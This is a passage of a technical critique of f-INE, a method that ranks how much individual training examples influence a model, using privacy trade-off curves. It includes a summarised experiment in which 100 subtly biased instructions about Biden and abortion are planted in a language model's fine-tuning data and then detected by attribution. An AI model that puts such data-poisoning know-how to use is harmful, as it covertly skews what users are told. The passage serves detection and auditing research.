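The engineer can go wrong in two ways. A type I error, or false alarm, is concluding that the image was missing when it was in the data. A type II error, or miss, is failing to notice that it was missing. A stricter threshold on the loss gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Let $P$ be the distribution of the loss with the image and $Q$ the distribution without it. The trade-off curve gives the lowest miss rate $\beta$ that any test can achieve for each false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

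$$T(P,Q)(\alpha)=\inf\{\beta : \text{false-alarm rate}\le\alpha\}$$

For an image with no effect, the curve is the straight line $1-\alpha$, and it falls further below that line as the influence grows. Like the distances of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the curve depends only on the two separate distributions, so it needs no coupling.

The curve comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result reveals about whether one person's record was in the data. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, express a privacy guarantee as a trade-off curve that no observer can beat. Their central case is the curve for telling a standard bell curve from one with its mean shifted by $\mu$:

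$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If the engineer has a 5 per cent false alarm rate and misses half of the removals, then $\mu = 1.64 - 0 = 1.64$. Dong and colleagues consider $\mu=0.5$ reasonably private and $\mu=1$ borderline. A value of $\mu=3$ gives almost no privacy, because an observer can keep both error rates at 7 per cent.

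Unlike a privacy guarantee, which has to hold for every possible dataset, f-influence concerns particular examples in one dataset. Panda and colleagues also give $\mu$ a sign to show the direction of the effect.

In the Gaussian example, removing the outlying measurement shifts the posterior by 0.16 of its width, so $\mu=0.16$. An engineer who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would miss the removal 93 per cent of the time. Unlike the t-value from a t-test, $\mu$ does not grow with the number of runs. Both can be large even when the effect is negligible.

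### Why noise removes a single ranking

Panda and colleagues motivate the curve with the earlier puzzle, in which two deletions have the same mean effect on accuracy. One always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and the other raises it by one percentage point in one run out of ten.

If nothing else varied between runs, the trade-off curves would be enough to rank the two deletions, because the steady one would be detectable in every run and the erratic one in only one run in ten. That ranking no longer holds once there is other noise. The table gives the lowest achievable miss rates when training noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, along with the $\mu$ that each pair of error rates implies. These figures are calculations, not results from the paper.

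| False alarms | Misses, steady deletion | Misses, erratic deletion | $\mu$, steady | $\mu$, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.7% | 90.7% | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 86.0% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 36.9% | 45.0% | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A strict test detects the erratic deletion more easily than the steady one, and the reverse is true for a lenient test. The curves cross, so neither deletion has more influence in every sense. The steady deletion only shifts a bell curve, so its $\mu$ is the same at every threshold, while the erratic deletion's $\mu$ varies with the threshold.

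### From many steps to one number

Panda and colleagues argue that the length of training restores the ranking. Imagine an observer who sees the weights after every step. Each step gives a faint clue about whether the image is in the data, and the best test adds up the clues, which are logarithms of likelihood ratios. By a version of the central limit theorem, the sum of many faint clues follows a bell curve, and the trade-off curve for the whole run approaches $G_\mu$. If the separate steps already have Gaussian curves with parameters $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, the exact result is

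$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}$$

A hundred steps with $\mu=0.1$ each together give $\mu=1$. Gaussian curves with different $\mu$ never cross between the endpoints, so sorting examples by $\mu$ would rank them all.

But the engineer sees only the finished network. Losing the record of the earlier steps cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart, so the engineer's curve lies on or above the observer's, and it need not be Gaussian. Even if both deletions in the table came from training with thousands of steps, their curves for final accuracy would still cross. The theorem therefore ranks upper limits on influence, and an example with a higher limit can have less influence on the final loss.

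The theorem also requires every step to reveal very little. Dong and colleagues apply it to private training, which adds random noise to the gradients to hide each example's contribution. Ordinary training adds no such noise, so from the same starting weights, a batch that contains the image generally produces weights that no other batch would. An observer who sees every step would therefore be certain that the image was in the data as soon as training used it. The theorem's conditions exclude steps that can reveal this much.

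### The algorithm

f-INE estimates $\mu$ for a set of training examples $S$, which may be a single image, as follows.

1. Train a main network and an auxiliary network from different initial weights, both on all the data.
2. After each epoch, draw two random batches from the data outside $S$, and add $S$ to one of them.
3. In the main network, compute the dot product of the test gradient with the gradient of each example in the batch, and average over the batch. Call the average $o_t$ for the batch with $S$ and $o'_t$ for the batch without it.
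4. Compute the same average for the batch with $S$ in the auxiliary network, and subtract it from both $o_t$ and $o'_t$.
5. For each threshold, let $\alpha$ be the share of "with" values at or above it and $\beta$ the share of "without" values at or below it. Convert each pair of rates into a $\mu$.
6. Keep the $\mu$ that is largest in size, whether positive or negative.

These averages are Grad-Dot applied to whole batches. Panda and colleagues use them instead of the loss because losses fall steadily during training, so successive values are strongly dependent. Subtracting the auxiliary network's values is meant to remove more of this dependence. Computation scales with data and model size at the same rate as TracIn's.

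Both networks train on $S$ throughout, and the "without" values come only from leaving $S$ out of the measured batch. f-INE therefore measures the local effect that a step on $S$ would have on a network that has already learned from it, whereas f-influence is defined in terms of retraining.

The noise is also different, because much of the spread in step 3 comes from which other examples are in the batch. In a batch of 65, one example contributes 1/65 of the average. If its similarity to the test example is two standard deviations above that of typical data, it shifts the average by only about a quarter of the batch noise, so $\mu$ is about 0.25 in size. Larger batches would lower this figure without changing the example's effect on a trained network.

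The subtraction in step 4 also leaves the "without" values noisier than the "with" values. The auxiliary value uses the same batch as $o_t$, so some of the batch noise cancels, but it uses a different batch from $o'_t$, so the noise adds up. If the two networks' values for the same batch have a correlation of 0.75, the "without" values have twice the standard deviation of the "with" values, even when $S$ is no different from the rest of the data. The formula then gives $\mu=1.16$ at the threshold with 1 per cent false alarms and −1.16 at the opposite end. This imbalance affects every example in a similar way, so the ranking by size may still hold, but the sign would be close to random for examples with little effect. Using one auxiliary value for each batch would avoid the problem.

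### Keeping the largest $\mu$

If the two sets of values followed bell curves with equal spread, every threshold would give the same $\mu$ apart from sampling error, so keeping the largest estimate would select the one with the largest upward error. Otherwise, $\mu$ depends on the threshold, as it did for the erratic deletion, and the largest value describes one end of the distribution. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) reports the same difficulty for privacy tests. For non-Gaussian distributions, the largest estimates of $\mu$ came from thresholds with very few false alarms, where uncertainty was large even with 100,000 samples.

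f-INE typically has 100 values on each side. At a threshold between the highest "with" value and the highest "without" value, one of the error rates is exactly 0 or 1, and the formula gives an infinite $\mu$. The software must therefore skip or cap such thresholds. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) warns against trusting infinite estimates from small samples, because two more trials could bring the estimate down to zero.

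Keeping only thresholds with rates between 1 and 99 per cent limits $\mu$ to at most 4.65, but chance alone still produces sizeable scores. With 100 independent values on each side and no difference between the two distributions, the largest $\mu$ would exceed 0.5 in absolute value about three times out of four, by a rough calculation. A score of 0.5 is twice the 0.25 calculated above for an example that does stand out.

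*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), on which f-INE draws, replaces the observed error rates with upper confidence limits before applying the formula, which gives a lower limit for $\mu$. With 5 false alarms and 50 misses out of 100 each, the estimate of $\mu$ is 1.64 and its 95 per cent lower limit is 0.95. Even with no errors among 100 independent values on each side, the lower limit is only about 3.6.

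Those limits assume that the analyst chose the threshold in advance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many privacy audits tried several thresholds and reported the best one without correcting for the selection. Recomputing the audits with valid methods lowered the reported limits by 5 to 93 per cent. The simplest remedies are to divide the error level among the thresholds, or to choose the threshold on one part of the data and estimate $\mu$ on the rest. f-INE could use either, though splitting 100 checkpoints would leave few values for each task.

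Another approach is to work out how large the maximum influence would be by chance. For linear regression, *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) derives the distribution of the influence of the most influential set of observations, so that an analyst can judge whether the observed maximum is excessive.

### Checkpoints from one run

All the calculations above treat the 100 values as independent, which favours f-INE. Successive checkpoints share most of their training. If successive values had a correlation of 0.9 that faded geometrically with distance, 100 of them would estimate a mean about as precisely as five independent values. Fresh random batches at each checkpoint reduce this dependence, but only by adding noise unrelated to training.

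Privacy researchers have studied tests that use a single training run with many planted records. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for such tests, notes that training on the records together breaks the usual independence assumption. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) shows that the tests can still be valid. The auditor includes or omits each planted record at random, and the privacy guarantee limits the chance of guessing each choice correctly, even when the earlier choices are known. This argument doesn't apply to f-INE, because $S$ is always in the training data and nothing about it is random.

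Even independent checkpoints would all come from one seed, so they could not reveal how results differ between seeds. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* reports on three models trained with identical settings but different seeds. All three acquired the behaviour under study, with measured strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The length of the gradient separated the relevant training attempts from the others on the first seed, its direction did on the second, and both did on the third.

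### Batch order and wrong labels

The clearest contrast between f-INE and earlier methods comes from an experiment in which Panda and colleagues swapped two MNIST images. Their conference poster gives the first image's score in each position. It also gives a consistency score, which measures how much the sets of selected examples overlap across seeds (1 means identical sets).

| Method | Image used early | Image used later | Consistency across seeds |
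|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 8.65 | 3.42 | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 0.564 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 0.736 |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 0.938 |

Moving the image lowered its f-INE score by 12 per cent and its TracIn score by 61 per cent. An engineer who plans to retrain with a new batch order would want a score that doesn't depend on the old order. But a network may learn more from an image that comes first, so a score that hardly changes could be wrong for someone who wants to explain that particular network. Because the experiment did not retrain without the image in either position, it doesn't show which method was more accurate.

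Panda and colleagues also mislabelled 20 per cent of the MNIST training images and ranked all the images by self-influence. On average, f-INE found 13.85 per cent more of the wrong labels than TRAK and 3.83 per cent more than influence functions, but only 0.05 per cent more than TracIn. On CIFAR-10, f-INE again did about as well as TracIn and better than the other two. Over three runs, the variance of its recall (the share of wrong labels found) was 0.01, against 0.02 for TracIn.

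TracIn adds up much the same gradient products that f-INE tests, so the tie suggests that comparing whole distributions did little to improve the detection of wrong labels. f-INE was somewhat more stable, though three runs give only a rough estimate of variance.

The dot products assume plain gradient descent, but Panda and colleagues trained their classifiers with Adam at a learning rate of 0.005. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measured the effect of such a mismatch on a more detailed formula that follows the training path. For a small MNIST network trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain-descent version of the formula had a rank correlation of only 0.075 with the actual effects of skipping an example at one step, compared with 0.205 for the version written for AdamW. At a learning rate a hundred times smaller, the correlations were 0.715 and 0.786.

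### Biased instructions in a language model

The largest experiment uses the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with model answers, after adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Compared with a model trained on clean data, negative answers to test questions rose by 40 per cent for Biden and 60 per cent for abortion. The added instructions therefore had the intended effect as a group, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

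LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, averages the cosine similarities of gradients over checkpoints. f-INE used the same cosines, from 100 checkpoints, but tested their distributions instead of averaging them. On average over three training runs, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the biased Biden instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS and about 20 per cent for a random order. f-INE also did better on abortion. Someone cleaning the dataset by hand who read the top fifth of the ranking would find at least 30 of the 50 Biden instructions with f-INE, compared with 22 with LESS. This is the best evidence that f-INE is useful, and it does not depend on whether $\mu$ has the meaning that the theory gives it.

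One of the instructions is to write a story about Biden's childhood, and the answer becomes slightly negative at the end. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and ranked it in the top tenth, while LESS gave it 0.04. Panda and colleagues explain that the two distributions had similar means, but the one without the instruction had a long right tail. That explanation conflicts with the theory, because two distributions that differ mainly in one tail are not shifted bell curves, so no single $\mu$ describes the difference between them.

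The tail may also have nothing to do with the instruction. By the paper's definitions, the tail consists of batches that leave the instruction out. A random batch of 64 from this dataset contains about three of the other biased Biden instructions, and a batch with more of them would probably have a gradient unusually similar to the test question's. Scoring a few harmless instructions against the same stored batches would show whether they have similar tails.

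f-INE's scores were also steadier than those of LESS. For each instruction, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its score over three runs by the size of its mean score. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64 per cent lower for f-INE.

Part of that reduction may come from keeping the largest $\mu$. If an instruction's score has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio is 1. Adding 0.6 to the score in every run lowers the ratio to 0.25 without making the score any more informative. Averages such as those of LESS can be close to zero for most instructions, which makes the ratio very large. Comparing the rankings from the three runs would be fairer.

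Even a fair comparison would measure only reproducibility, and a stable estimator can be overconfident, as Grad-Cos was in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

### The missing comparison with retraining

By the definition of f-influence, the right check is to train many networks with $S$ and many without it, using new seeds, and measure how well the test loss separates the two groups. The paper does not report this comparison for any example. Its evidence is that the method finds wrong labels and biased instructions, and that its scores agree between runs.

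If the childhood story's $\mu$ of 2.64 applies to retraining, someone who saw one model's test loss could detect the absence of that single instruction 84 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent false alarms. That seems implausible when 49 other biased instructions remain in the data. High scores like this one would take little computation to check. If the score were right, ten fine-tuning runs with the instruction and ten without it would give a t-value of about 5.9.

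Checking the ranking would take more runs. One could choose 20 instructions from across the range of f-INE scores, then fine-tune ten times with each one removed and ten times on the full data, for a total of 210 runs. If the scores from retraining followed the f-INE ranking, this would support the shortcut even if the values of $\mu$ were too large. If they did not, it would take more seeds to determine whether the ranking was wrong or the effects were too small to measure.

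No later work seems to have run this check. Vary and colleagues came closest, comparing TRAK, EK-FAC, TracIn and a method called SOURCE with repeated retraining, but they did not include f-INE. They have published the outputs of their retrained networks, so anyone could calculate a linear datamodeling score for f-INE without training those networks again. Testing whether f-INE captures the whole distribution, as claimed, would still require many runs with and without the same examples.
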